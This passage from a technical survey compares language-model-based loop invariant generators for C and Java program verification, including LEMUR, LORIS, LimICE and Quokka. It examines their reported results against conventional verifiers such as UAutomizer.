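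Kamath and colleagues wrote invariants by hand for the 71 programs that Loopy couldn't verify, and 44 needed a disjunction (an "or"). Many of these loops have several phases. In one, x and y rise together until x reaches 50, and then y falls. Nine programs needed a more precise fact than GPT-4 had found, five needed a clause with at least three variables, and three needed floating-point reasoning. In the other ten, GPT-4's invariants were correct but Frama-C couldn't verify them. UAutomizer, which doesn't use a language model, verified 430 of the 469 programs but missed 31 that Loopy verified.

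### Ranking candidates to save verifier calls

If a model produces hundreds of complete invariants and only one is correct, a system can save time by checking the most promising ones first. Chakraborty, Lahiri and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking LLM-Generated Loop Invariants for Program Verification*, trained a ranker called iRank to do this. An embedding model Φ turns the problem p and the candidate i into lists of numbers, and a small trained network Ψ transforms both. The score is the absolute cosine similarity of the results:

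$$\sigma(p, i) = \left|\cos\big(\Psi(\Phi(p)),\ \Psi(\Phi(i))\big)\right|$$

Training pushes the score towards 1 for verified invariants and towards 0 for wrong ones. The system then gives the candidates to the SMT solver Z3 in order of score.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested iRank on problems that a model had already solved within ten minutes, 250 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 188 for GPT-4. When GPT-3.5-turbo's candidates were left in the order it generated them, the correct invariant had a median position of 62. This baseline is too easy to beat, because generation stopped at the first correct invariant, which was therefore last in the list. Shuffling the list lowers the median to 31, and iRank lowers it to 4. For GPT-4, shuffling gives about 5 and iRank gives 2. Ranking GPT-4's candidates by a standard measure of word overlap with the problem, which needs no training, gives 3, so iRank's advantage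 there is small.

Ranking makes the search faster but doesn't add correct invariants to the list. Chakraborty and colleagues treated the resources used by model calls as negligible compared with those used by calls to Z3, and noted that iRank may not reduce the total when model calls account for most of it. They expect a larger benefit in Dafny, where a wrong invariant can take up a programmer's time as well as the solver's.

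### LEMUR: using a guess as an assumption

Loopy relies on a deductive verifier, so the model has to supply every invariant. *Lemur* (Wu, Barrett and Narodytska, 2023) uses automatic verifiers instead, so the model only has to suggest a useful intermediate step.

LEMUR first treats the model's suggestion as an *assumption*, a condition placed at some line of the program. Any run that doesn't satisfy the condition at that line ends there. If the verifier proves the main property under the assumption, LEMUR tries to prove the assumption itself. In the table, p is the current goal and q is the model's suggestion.

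| Rule | When it applies | What LEMUR does |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | The verifier can't settle p | Asks the model for q and assumes it |
| Repair 1 | The verifier still can't settle p when it assumes q | Asks the model for a better q |
| Decide | The verifier proves p when it assumes q | Drops the assumption and makes q the new goal |
| Repair 2 | The verifier refutes q as a goal | Returns to p and assumes a revised q |
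| Backtrack | The verifier can't prove q as a goal | Returns to p and assumes a different suggestion |
| Success | The verifier proves the current goal with no assumption | Reports that the original property holds |
| Fail | The verifier refutes the original property | Reports a bug |

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with an unsigned 32-bit variable x that starts at 0 and grows by 4 in each iteration. The property to prove is x ≠ 30. In SV-COMP, 19 of 24 tools failed on a similar task. Suppose the model's first guess is that x is even. This is true, but 30 is also even, so the verifier still can't prove the property. After a repair, the guess becomes x mod 4 = 0. This implies the property, because 30 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, so LEMUR makes it the new goal. The new goal is inductive, and the verifier can prove it. It still holds if x overflows, because 2³² is a multiple of 4.

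Now suppose the model suggests x mod 4 = 1. Since x starts at 0, this assumption ends every run at the first iteration, before x can reach 30, so the verifier proves the property under the assumption. That proof is worthless, but LEMUR doesn't stop there, because the Decide rule makes x mod 4 = 1 the next goal. The verifier refutes it at x = 0, and LEMUR goes back to try something else.

The method's proofs are sound because a true assumption never ends a run. If the verifier proves q for the original program, adding q as an assumption leaves all runs unchanged, so a proof of p under q is also a proof of p without it. If LEMUR needed a second suggestion to prove q, the same reasoning applies first to the proof of q and then to the proof of p. Refutations are also sound. Assumptions can only remove runs, so a violation that the verifier finds under an assumption also occurs in the original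 program.

LEMUR can sometimes use a suggestion that is not an invariant. If the verifier proves p both when it assumes q and when it assumes "not q", the two cases may cover every run. This only works if q stays true or stays false throughout each run, as a condition on an unchanging input would. If q could change partway through, a run might break both assumptions before it violated p, and neither proof would cover the violation.

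### When repair works better than another answer

When a model writes a wrong invariant, the system can send it an error report and ask for a repair, or ask for a fresh answer. Repair has the clearest advantage when fresh answers have stopped helping and the report identifies something the model can fix. In Loopy, the benefit of more answers levelled off after about eight. Replacing the last seven answers with repairs verified 15 more programs without increasing the total number of answers. Most later studies don't compare the two methods using equal resources.

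In *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing*, Akhond, Chakraborty and Uddin (2025) asked GPT-4o to repair 420 of its own failed invariants, two for each of 210 problems written as SMT formulas. GPT-4o repaired 6% of them when given the verifier's error message, and 16% when also given the variable values that caused the failure. Some repairs only removed a stray word, such as "code", from the start of the formula. For comparison, ten fresh answers, from a prompt with instructions, solved only 27% of the problems. Akhond and colleagues didn't test how many of the 420 failures a single fresh answer would have fixed.

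Solved examples helped much more than instructions. With 50 answers per problem, GPT-4o solved 40% of the problems from a plain prompt, 49% with instructions and 76% with similar solved problems in the prompt. But Akhond and colleagues took the examples from the same benchmark, and some were nearly identical to the problem being tested. In one pair they show, the loop and starting values are the same, and the example's postcondition implies the one to be proved. GPT-4o could have solved that problem by copying the example's invariant. Combining instructions with examples gave the highest score, 78%, but this figure leaves out the 53% of prompts that exceeded the token limit.

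The amount of repair needed also depends on the model. Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Loop Invariant Generation*, passed Z3's counterexamples to three of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. All three solved all 133 Code2Inv problems within the limit of five proposals per problem, compared with the 107 that Bharti and colleagues cite for LEMUR with GPT-4. The largest model, o1, solved every problem on its first proposal, while o1-mini needed feedback for 5 problems and o3-mini for 38.

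The perfect score of 133 out of 133 is suspicious because it includes the nine problems that Ryan and colleagues had removed as false. Bharti and colleagues also describe their use of Z3 in two different ways. In one, they combine the negations of all three conditions in a single query, so Z3 searches for values that break all three at once. This would be unsound. No values can break the entry condition for the candidate "true", so that candidate would always pass. In the other, Z3 checks each condition separately, which is sound and fits their worked example. Corrected versions of the nine problems could also explain the score. Until someone settles this, the score is weak evidence of what the models can do.

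*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Loop Invariant Generation via Weakest Precondition Reasoning* (King, Koutavas and Kovács, 2025) describes NeuroInv, a system that gives the model a procedure to follow before any repair. The model starts from the postcondition and works backwards, calculating the weakest precondition of each piece of code, which is the most general condition that guarantees a given result afterwards. When it reaches a loop, it proposes an invariant, judges whether preservation and exit hold, and revises the invariant if either fails. The model can get any of these steps wrong, so OpenJML, a deductive verifier for Java, checks the result and returns counterexamples for up to five repairs.

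On 150 Java programs, OpenAI's o4-mini succeeded in 66.4% of runs with a simple prompt, 84.7% with backward reasoning alone and 99.5% with OpenJML's feedback as well. Retrying could explain much of this gain, since at least one of five answers to the simple prompt was correct for 91% of programs. But with backward reasoning alone, the model never succeeded on five programs. Its invariants for them failed on entry, which became clear only at the end of its reasoning, when it could no longer go back. OpenJML's feedback led to correct invariants for all five. On ten harder programs, with between 2 and 12 loops, the three methods' success rates were 14%, 40% and 62%. Nearly all the failures came when the model used up its attempts to satisfy its own checks before any candidate reached OpenJML.

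A counterexample shows what is wrong with an invariant but not the reasoning error that led the model to propose it. *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents LORIS, a system that looks for that error. In the paper's example, j counts up from 1 while j ≤ m, and each iteration adds 1 to a or subtracts 1 from it. The program asserts that a ends up between −m and m. The model correctly proposed that a lies between −(j − 1) and j − 1 and that j ≥ 1, but it left out the upper bound on j. When told only that the invariants were insufficient, it replaced the useful fact about a with the assertion itself, which isn't inductive.

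LORIS instead prompts the model to prove the failed condition step by step in ordinary language. A separate session of the same model translates each step into a logical implication, which Z3 checks. Here the model inferred j = m + 1 from j > m after the loop. Z3 found that this doesn't follow, LORIS reported the faulty step, and the model added j ≤ m + 1. Frama-C then accepted the proof.

Li and colleagues ran LORIS five times on each of 460 C programs. With GPT-4.1, 305 programs had a correct first answer in at least one run. Another 140 succeeded only after feedback, for a total of 445. This is good evidence that feedback helps, because the first answers in all five runs had failed on those 140 programs. But the repairs used extra model calls, so the comparison doesn't show whether feedback works better than using those calls for more fresh answers.

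The comparison with counterexample feedback has a similar problem. LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv, the two systems that give the model counterexamples, also build invariants from separate pieces, so the type of feedback isn't the only way they differ from LORIS. With GPT-4.1, LORIS succeeded in 93.1% of runs on the main benchmark, LaM4Inv in 84.6% and Clause2Inv in 84.9%. On 50 more programs with nonlinear properties, the rates were 83.2%, 38.8% and 76.0%. All three systems had the same time and token limits, but LORIS used about four times as many tokens per success as Clause2Inv on the main benchmark. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, Clause2Inv did slightly better than LORIS on that benchmark, 82.6% against 81.9%.

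The translation step is also unreliable. Li and colleagues checked 108 translated steps by hand and found 18 errors. A bad translation can give the model a misleading hint, but it can't produce a false proof.

LORIS works less well when the model gets the program's overall behavior wrong. In one failure, GPT-4.1 treated a branch that changes the sign of `y` as reachable, although it can never run. The feedback led the model to adjust its facts about negative values of `y`, which never occur. In another program, the invariant had to depend on a variable called `flag`. After feedback that preservation had failed, the model never mentioned `flag`, and either deleted the invariant or weakened it until it was inductive but no longer proved the assertion.

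## Can correct invariants be assembled from fragments of wrong ones?

LORIS and the other repair systems prompt the model to fix a wrong invariant. The alternative is to keep the parts that are right. Loopy does this by pooling several answers and using Houdini to delete the bad facts, so that the model, as Kamath and colleagues put it, only has to produce the ingredients. The number of solver calls grows only linearly with the number of answers. But Houdini can't join facts with "or", and 44 of the 71 programs Loopy failed on needed an invariant that does. Several later systems can also join facts this way.

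### A loop with two phases

```
x := 0
y := 50
while x < 100 do
    x := x + 1
    if x > 50 then y := y + 1
assert y = 100
```

For the first 50 iterations, y stays at 50 while x catches up. After that they rise together, and both end at 100. This invariant, with three clauses joined by "and", proves the assertion:

- **Bound:** x ≤ 100.
- **Flat phase:** x > 50 ∨ y = 50. Until x passes 50, y is 50.
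- **Rising phase:** x ≤ 50 ∨ y = x. Once x has passed 50, y equals x.

When the loop ends, x is at least 100, so the bound gives x = 100 and the rising-phase clause gives y = 100. This step doesn't use the flat-phase clause, but the proof needs it to show that each iteration preserves the rising-phase clause. The rising-phase clause alone allows any value of y while x is at most 50, including x = 50 and y = 0. One more iteration from that state gives x = 51 and y = 1, which violates the clause. The flat-phase clause excludes that state by requiring y = 50 when x = 50, so the next state is x = 51 and y = 51. In IC3's terms, the rising-phase clause is inductive relative to the flat-phase clause, while the bound and the flat-phase clause are each inductive on their own.

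A model can write every comparison in this invariant without combining them correctly. One answer might be x ≤ 100 ∧ y = 50, which describes the first half of the run, and another might be y = x, which describes the second. Houdini keeps only x ≤ 100 if it receives x ≤ 100, x > 50, x ≤ 50, y = 50 and y = x as separate candidates, but it keeps all three complete clauses if it receives those instead. So the hard part is knowing which comparisons to join with "or". These five comparisons give 15 clauses of one or two comparisons, and there are more than 32,000 ways to join those clauses with "and". Trying every combination soon becomes impractical as the pool grows.

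### LaM4Inv: testing fragments on real runs

Wu, Cao and colleagues built LaM4Inv (*LLM Meets Bounded Model Checking*, 2024) on the observation that several answers together usually contain all the parts of a correct invariant. In their example, lo starts at 0 and hi at 2 × mid. Each iteration adds 1 to lo and subtracts 1 from both hi and mid. When mid reaches 0, the loop ends and the program asserts that lo = hi. The invariant is hi − lo = 2 × mid ∧ mid ≥ 0. None of the GPT model's four answers was sufficient, but one contained only hi − lo = 2 × mid, and two others included mid ≥ 0.

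LaM4Inv prompts the model for a complete invariant and checks it with an SMT solver. If the check fails, LaM4Inv splits the candidate at each outermost "and" and inserts the parts into the program as assertions, before the loop and at the start and end of each iteration. A bounded model checker unrolls the loop a fixed number of times and searches for runs that violate them. LaM4Inv joins the surviving parts with "and" and checks the combined invariant with the SMT solver. If that check also fails, LaM4Inv adds the counterexample to the next prompt.

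This filter tests whether a fact is true in actual runs, whereas Houdini tests whether it is inductive. The filter therefore keeps the rising-phase clause, which Houdini would delete if no answer had yet included the flat-phase clause. The lo and hi example is weaker evidence for the filter, because hi − lo = 2 × mid fails only the exit check, so Houdini would keep it too.

However, false facts can also survive. In the two-phase loop, y = 50 holds for the first 50 iterations, so a checker that unrolls the loop 50 times or fewer finds no violation. If LaM4Inv adds y = 50 to the correct clauses, the SMT solver rejects the whole conjunction. LaM4Inv also can't join two separate facts with "or", so the language model has to supply every disjunction. LaM4Inv can only remove an alternative that never holds in the unrolled runs.

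LaM4Inv solved 309 of 316 C problems, and the best of eight earlier tools solved 219. The eight did not include UAutomizer, which had beaten Loopy on Loopy's own benchmark.

### Clause2Inv and LimICE: building the "or"

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Clause2Inv*, used a symbolic search to choose the connectives. The model writes only single comparisons, such as y = x, and the search combines them into complete candidates, guided by earlier counterexamples. An SMT solver checks each candidate. When the search runs out of new candidates, Clause2Inv prompts the model for more comparisons. Fan and colleagues found several cases in which the model had already written every comparison in a correct invariant but Clause2Inv failed to combine them.

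Their own system, LimICE (July 2026), looks for one lemma at a time. It keeps the three kinds of counterexample from ICE learning: positive examples (CE<sub>p</sub>), negative examples (CE<sub>n</sub>) and implication pairs (CE<sub>i</sub>). A new lemma ψ must satisfy

$$\forall p \in CE_p:\ \psi(p) \qquad \exists n \in CE_n:\ \neg\psi(n) \qquad \forall (s,s') \in CE_i:\ \psi(s) \Rightarrow \psi(s')$$

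Standard ICE requires a candidate invariant to exclude every negative example, but LimICE requires a lemma to exclude at least one. The SMT solver then checks that the lemma holds on entry and is inductive relative to the lemmas already accepted. After accepting a lemma, LimICE discards the negative examples that the lemma excludes, along with any implication pair whose first state it excludes. These are no longer needed because the final invariant is the conjunction of all the lemmas, so it is already false in those states.

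In the two-phase loop, the step from x = 50, y = 0 to x = 51, y = 1 is an implication pair that rules out the rising-phase clause. If LimICE has accepted the flat-phase clause, it can discard this pair because the flat-phase clause is false at x = 50, y = 0, and the rising-phase clause then passes.

The proof needs the flat-phase clause, but under this objective the clause can't qualify as a lemma by itself while LimICE has any negative examples left. Every negative example for this loop has x ≥ 100, and the clause is true in all those states. However, when the solver rejects a candidate because it fails preservation, LimICE joins it with each of the other usable clauses and tries the results. The flat-phase and rising-phase clauses together are inductive and exclude states such as x = 100, y = 7, so LimICE can add them as one lemma.

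Before the first model call, LimICE takes the precondition, the postcondition, the branch conditions and their negations from the program text and joins them in pairs with "or". For the two-phase loop, this produces x > 50 ∨ y = 50, so the model only has to supply x ≤ 100 and y = x. If the model starts repeating itself, LimICE gives it the lemmas found so far, prompts it to explain why they don't prove the property, and uses the explanation to prompt it for new comparisons. If the search still finds no candidate, the decision-tree learner ICE-DT makes up to 30 attempts to learn the missing part from the remaining counterexamples.

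One benchmark has a loop whose behavior changes when x reaches 2,500, 7,500 and 12,500. By the time LimICE solved it, the pool held 91 comparisons, which could form 4,186 clauses of one or two comparisons each. The invariant LimICE found consisted of seven fairly simple lemmas. None of the other tools solved this benchmark.

### How much does each part of LimICE contribute?

Fan and colleagues ran LimICE, Clause2Inv and LaM4Inv with DeepSeek V3.2 and a limit of ten minutes per problem, then repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model.

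| System | Linear (367) | Nonlinear (50) | Linear, 7B model | Nonlinear, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimICE | 349 | 47 | 326 | 32 |
| Clause2Inv | 311 | 38 | 258 | 28 |
| LaM4Inv | 292 | 31 | 221 | 10 |
| Best generator without a language model | 263 | 20 | – | – |

With DeepSeek, LimICE solved linear problems in 15.2 seconds on average and nonlinear ones in 8.8 seconds. Of the 18 linear problems it did not solve, 17 were among 54 that Fan and colleagues had adapted from a Horn-clause competition.

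On the older linear problems, LimICE's lead depends on whose figures we use for the other systems. In one test, LimICE solved 312 of 313 problems, Clause2Inv solved 289 and LaM4Inv solved 274. But a table in *Neuro-Symbolic Software Verification* (Pirzada, Parsert and colleagues, 2026) lists published scores of 312 out of 316 for Clause2Inv and 309 for LaM4Inv on almost the same problems. Fan and colleagues had corrected errors in the benchmark and removed trivial cases, which made it slightly harder, and the models also differed. The new competition problems are better evidence for LimICE's advantage. It solved 37 of those 54, and Clause2Inv solved 22.

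An ablation study removes parts of a system to see what each one contributes. In the next table, each of the middle three additions is made separately to the basic version. The hard problems are the linear ones left after Fan and colleagues removed those that the search methods of both LimICE and Clause2Inv solved quickly.

| Version | All linear (367) | Hard linear (105) |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes complete invariants | 195 | 21 |
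| Basic LimICE: model writes comparisons, search builds lemmas | 322 | 63 |
| Basic + asking why the proof fails | 333 | 71 |
| Basic + conditions from the program text | 342 | 80 |
| Basic + ICE-DT | 339 | 77 |
| Full LimICE | 349 | 87 |

Taking conditions from the program text helped more than either of the other additions, and it requires no model calls.

To test whether building one lemma at a time helps, Fan and colleagues gave Clause2Inv's search and LimICE's search the same comparisons, taken from ten rounds of model output, and averaged the results over five such sets. LimICE's search solved 309 linear problems and Clause2Inv's solved 298. On the nonlinear problems, LimICE's search had a larger lead, 46 to 36, with about the same number of solver calls. This is the best-controlled result in the paper, because neither chance variation in the model's output nor LimICE's extra components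 can explain it. It also shows that the order of assembly matters little on most linear problems.

### Other ways to combine a model with a symbolic engine

Wang, Wang and Cheng (2026), in *BALI*, divide the program rather than the invariant. Their system lists the paths through the loop's branches and asks the model for clauses about one path at a time. An SMT solver checks the clauses, and BALI joins the results for the two sides of a branch with "or". The model then uses these summaries to propose an invariant for the whole program. Each side of the "or" still needs the right condition. For the two-phase loop, y = 50 ∨ y = x is true in every run but not inductive, since it allows the state x = 3, y = 3, and the next state, x = 4, y = 3, violates it. Wang and colleagues report higher accuracy than existing tools on some SV-COMP programs but give no figures, and they had not yet automated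 the whole process.

Pirzada and colleagues built VerIbMC to run entirely on local computers, for organisations that can't send their source code to a cloud service. It first tries to verify the program with the verifier ESBMC alone. It then tests every simple comparison between two variables, or between a variable and a constant, and keeps the inductive ones. It calls a language model only if these don't complete the proof. When ESBMC rejects the model's answer, VerIbMC splits it, tests the parts and combines those that pass with the facts it already has.

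Pirzada and colleagues illustrate this with the loop from the previous section that sets y to 10 − x, for which GPT-4 needed four rounds of repair in Loopy. In their example, the model proposes y = 0 ∧ (x = 1 ∨ y + x = 11). The y = 0 part is wrong because y can have any value on entry. VerIbMC drops it and keeps the disjunction, which proves y < 10 without repair. This works because the model's wrong answer already contained the disjunction the proof needed.

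However, VerIbMC tests each part on its own, so it misses facts that are inductive only relative to others. If the model proposed the flat-phase and rising-phase clauses for the two-phase loop but omitted x ≤ 100, VerIbMC would reject the rising-phase clause and list it as disproved in the next prompt, even though it is true and necessary. The only feedback VerIbMC carries between rounds is its lists of proved, disproved and undecided facts. Pirzada and colleagues also tried adding ESBMC's concrete counterexamples, but this didn't help and often made the results worse, especially for small models.

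HornCraft, which Jiang presented in October 2026, collects fragments from the symbolic engine as well as the model. It works on constrained Horn clauses and first runs the solver Spacer for ten seconds. If Spacer doesn't finish, GPT-5.6 Sol proposes simple facts about each unknown predicate, and Houdini filters them. The model can also request another short Spacer run that starts from the surviving facts. If that run doesn't settle the problem, HornCraft breaks up the invariants Spacer established during it and adds the pieces to the pool.

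HornCraft can also find bugs by assembling fragments of an execution. In Jiang's example of a bug that appears only after 1,000 iterations, the model proposes a shortcut that covers two of the first 500 iterations and adds 4 to x. It also supplies the state between the two iterations, so the solver can check both by substitution without searching for that state. Two of these shortcuts combine into one for four iterations, and repeated doubling gives one for 256. Shortcuts for 256, 128, 64, 32, 16 and 4 iterations add up to the 500 of the first phase. When Jiang switched the shortcuts off, the number of bugs HornCraft found in the 260 tasks that Spacer had failed to solve fell from 42 to 22. The number of proofs fell only from 186 to 180, and since each figure comes from a single run, that difference could be chance.

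### Do stronger models make assembly unnecessary?

VerIbMC provides the most direct comparison across models. The table shows how many of 499 problems it solved with and without the symbolic steps. Without these steps, VerIbMC still ran ESBMC on each program first, but it accepted the model's invariants only as a whole.

| Model | Without symbolic steps | With symbolic steps, mean of three runs | Gain |
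|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 307 | 336 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 328 | 350 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 380 | 381 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 409 | 424 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 428 | 429 | 1 |

Pirzada and colleagues report slightly larger gains because they compare the best of three runs with a single run. For GPT-OSS-120B, the best run solved 431 problems against 428, but the other two runs also solved 428, so there is no clear gain for this model. The comparison also switches off both the initial search through simple comparisons and the splitting of the model's answers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. That search alone solved 75 problems that ESBMC had not settled, though GPT-OSS-120B could evidently find the same facts by itself.

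Other results also suggest this. The three OpenAI reasoning models that Bharti and colleagues tested needed only one or two proposals per problem on Code2Inv's benchmark, with no assembly, though doubts about the solver check weaken that evidence. In tests by Li and colleagues, LORIS clearly beat Clause2Inv with GPT-4.1 but not with GPT-4o-mini. Quokka's designers also argue for simpler systems.

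In LimICE's ablation, by contrast, DeepSeek V3.2, a fairly recent model, solved 195 linear problems with complete invariants and 322 when a search combined its comparisons. But the first figure probably understates what DeepSeek can do alone. It solved only 70 of the 133 Code2Inv problems, whereas GPT-OSS-120B solved 127 without VerIbMC's symbolic steps, though with ESBMC's help. Fan and colleagues ran DeepSeek through the software for LaM4Inv, whose published prompt includes an instruction not to explain the answer. If they used that prompt, they may have prevented the step-by-step reasoning that makes newer models better at this task.

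The case for assembly is much stronger for small models. LimICE with the 7B model solved 326 linear problems, more than Clause2Inv solved with DeepSeek V3.2. ICE-DT accounts for 39 of these, but the other 287 are still more than the 258 that Clause2Inv solved with the 7B model. Results on nonlinear problems depend more on the model, because ICE-DT compares only linear expressions. ICE-DT solved none of the nonlinear problems in the 7B test, and LimICE's score on them fell from 47 to 32.

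It is still unclear how much assembling fragments helps strong models on hard problems. Most of the problems in these comparisons have a single loop over a few integers, and GPT-OSS-120B already solves most of them without assembly. HornCraft, which combines GPT-5.6 Sol with Houdini and facts from Spacer, has harder tasks. But Jiang tested only the effect of removing the shortcuts, so we don't know how many of the 186 proofs GPT-5.6 Sol could have found by writing complete invariants.

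## Do language models beat the best conventional verifiers on C programs?

Most of the comparisons in the last two sections compare systems that use language models with each other or with small research tools. Full conventional verifiers such as UAutomizer are harder to beat. There is good evidence that language models help UAutomizer prove some programs it can't prove alone, and some evidence that they speed up proofs. The evidence that they prove more programs overall within a time limit, or cost less, is weak.

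Much of the evidence comes from Quokka, a system that Wei and colleagues first released as InvBench and call "evaluation-oriented" in their ICML 2026 abstract. Quokka does very little to the model's output, which makes it easier to see what a guess contributes.

### Quokka's two queries

Quokka gives the model a C program and a list of its loop headers. The model chooses one header and proposes one condition q there, even if the program has several loops. Quokka then starts two runs of UAutomizer in parallel:

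- **Truth query:** does q always hold at that point in the original program?
- **Goal query:** does the assertion hold if UAutomizer can assume q?

Let V(P, A, p) be the verifier's answer about property p in program P under the assumptions A. The answer is T (proved), F (refuted) or U (no verdict). For a target assertion p*, the two queries are

$$d_a = V(P, \varnothing, q) \qquad d_b = V(P, \{q\}, p^{\star})$$

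and Quokka combines the answers as follows.

| Truth query | Goal query | Quokka's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| T | T | The assertion is true |
| T, F or U | F | The assertion is false |
| T | U | No verdict |
| F or U | T or U | No verdict |

Both verdicts are sound if UAutomizer's own T and F answers are correct. The reasons are the same as for LEMUR, since a true assumption never ends a run early and no assumption can add a violation.

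For the proof to work, q must be true but need not be inductive, because UAutomizer can find extra invariants while it works on either query. In the ACSL example from the first section, Frama-C needs the annotation x + y = 10 before it accepts 0 ≤ x < 11, but UAutomizer could find x + y = 10 itself.

This makes Quokka's total score hard to interpret, because a useless guess can still lead to a proof. If the model always answered "true", the truth query would be trivial, the goal query would be the original problem, and Quokka would solve essentially the same programs as UAutomizer alone. The relevant number is how many programs Quokka solves that UAutomizer doesn't.

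### Nine models on 866 programs

Wei and colleagues selected 866 programs with loops from SV-COMP's collection. The programs average 52 lines, compared with 18 in LaM4Inv's benchmark, and some have multiple loops, multiple functions, arrays or pointers. In the table, "extra" programs are those that Quokka solved within the time limit and UAutomizer alone did not. The limits include the time the model takes to answer.

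| Model | Verified invariants | Extra at 60 s | Extra at 500 s | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 342 | 5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 419 | 5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 487 | 13 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 500 | 11 | 0 | 0.6 |
| o3 | 550 | 17 | 1 | 8.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 620 | 16 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 689 | 17 | 1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 694 | 15 | 1 | 1.4 |
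| GPT-5.2 | 710 | 21 | 1 | 1.1 |

GPT-5.2 wrote more than twice as many verifiable invariants as Llama-3.1-8B, but with 500 seconds it added only one program to UAutomizer's total. Wei and colleagues take the drop from 21 extra programs to 1 as a sign that models do poorly on the hardest problems.

The choice of programs could explain much of the drop. In an appendix, Wei and colleagues write that they focused on problems UAutomizer can solve within the time budget because they wanted to measure speed. As UAutomizer's time limit approaches that budget, fewer programs remain that Quokka could solve and UAutomizer could not. The experiment can therefore show that a guess saves time, but it provides little evidence of how often a guess makes an otherwise impossible proof possible.

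It also means that guesses can reduce the number of programs solved. With 500 seconds, Quokka and GPT-5.2 solved 710 programs, and UAutomizer by itself solved 709 of these. If UAutomizer can solve nearly all of the 866, GPT-5.2's guesses kept it from finishing on about 150 programs that it would have solved alone. Raising the limit to 1,200 seconds brought Quokka's total to 761, and 1,800 seconds added two more. Quokka could avoid most of these losses by running UAutomizer on the unmodified program as a third process.

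Prompting changed the number of verified invariants more than the number of extra programs. Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-5.2's verified invariants from 710 to 764, but the number of extra programs at 60 seconds fell from 21 to 20. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the number of verified invariants to 639 and made the average run slower.

The models may not have had much chance to reason. Quokka's standard prompt asks only for the location and condition, and GPT-5.2 answered in about a second. The reasoning models in earlier sections did well on small loops when they worked through a problem at length, so GPT-5.2 could probably do better than this test suggests. The test also leaves out Gemini models and anything newer than GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, including current models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

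### Many guesses just repeat the assertion

Wei and colleagues took a random sample of 50 cases in which verification had timed out and read the guesses by hand.

| Type of guess | Cases |
|---|---|
| Identical to the assertion | 19 |
| Nearly identical to the assertion | 4 |
| Trivial, such as a simple bound | 9 |
| Wrong | 7 |
| Strong and non-trivial, but still timed out | 5 |
| Correct, but the program's assertion was false | 6 |

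If a guess repeats the assertion, the goal query is trivial but the truth query is the original problem, so the guess saves UAutomizer no work. In one program the assertion was y² − 2x + y = 0, and the model proposed x = y(y + 1)/2, which is the same equation rearranged. ChatGPT also tended to copy assertions in the 2023 experiment with Frama-C and CPAchecker.

Only seven of the 50 guesses were wrong. The models could usually find a true fact, but not one that divided the proof into easier parts.

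Sometimes the model's invariant is correct but the verifier fails to prove it. In another program, c and y both start at 0 and go up by 1 in each iteration, and the model proposed c = y. A person can see at once that this is inductive, but UAutomizer failed to prove it in time. The loop also adds up fifth powers of y and asserts an equation that contains y⁶, which may have kept the solver from proving the easy part.

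Wei and colleagues also counted failures across the whole benchmark of 866 programs. UAutomizer refuted 56 of GPT-5.2's guesses and ran out of time on the truth query for 230, on the goal query for 139 and on both for 121. These 546 failures leave only 320 programs, so the breakdown can't use the same time limit as the count of 710 solved programs. It probably uses a stricter limit based on how long UAutomizer took to solve each program on its own. If so, GPT-5.2's guesses saved time on at most about 320 programs.

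### Do guesses make proofs faster?

Quokka solves more programs quickly when the model proposes several invariants. In the best-of-8 version, GPT-5.2 writes eight invariants, Quokka tests them in parallel, and the fastest proof counts. Wei and colleagues compared this version with older systems, after upgrading LEMUR and Clause2Inv to GPT-5.2. The table shows how many programs each system solved that UAutomizer alone did not.

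| System | 30 s | 60 s | 250 s | 500 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka, best of 8 | 41 | 25 | 7 | 3 |
| Quokka, one guess, two examples in the prompt | 33 | 20 | 6 | 2 |
| LEMUR, GPT-5.2 | 15 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| Clause2Inv, GPT-5.2 | 20 | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| Loopy | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| LaM4Inv | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

At 30 seconds, Quokka's best version solves about twice as many extra programs as any older system, but by 250 seconds LEMUR has caught up. Whether Quokka's simple design looks much better or hardly seems to matter therefore depends on the time allowed.

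The upgrade also made a difference. LEMUR solved 7 extra programs at 30 seconds with its original GPT-4, and 15 with GPT-5.2.

Some of Quokka's early lead comes from engineering rather than better invariants. Quokka runs its queries in parallel, while LEMUR tests candidates one at a time and waits up to 30 seconds before asking the model for more. Wei and colleagues also found execution failures in LEMUR's logs. LaM4Inv and Clause2Inv were at a disadvantage because their own benchmarks contain only short programs with a single loop. LaM4Inv also needs a person to prepare each program, and no script automates this.

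The 41 extra programs solved within 30 seconds saved time, since UAutomizer alone needed longer on each of them, but they make up only 5% of the benchmark. With a limit of 500 seconds, the best-of-8 version averaged 143.8 seconds per program, compared with 105.1 for a single guess from the standard prompt. These averages appear to count each unsolved program at the full limit. Eight guesses require 16 simultaneous runs of UAutomizer, and Wei and colleagues note that competition for memory and processors cancels out the benefit of sampling more than eight.

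Their tables don't include UAutomizer's own average time on the 866 programs, so the results support a speed-up for some programs, but not for C programs in general.

### How the baseline changes the verdict

Several systems from earlier sections looked much better than conventional tools in their own evaluations. Wei and colleagues ran UAutomizer and the original systems on two of the benchmarks from those evaluations. The table shows how many problems each tool solved within each length of time.

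| Benchmark | Tool | 10 s | 100 s | 300 s | 600 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaM4Inv's 316 problems | LaM4Inv | 144 | 286 | 295 | 299 |
| | UAutomizer | 299 | 299 | 299 | 299 |
| Loopy's 469 programs | Loopy | 0 | 133 | 353 | 403 |
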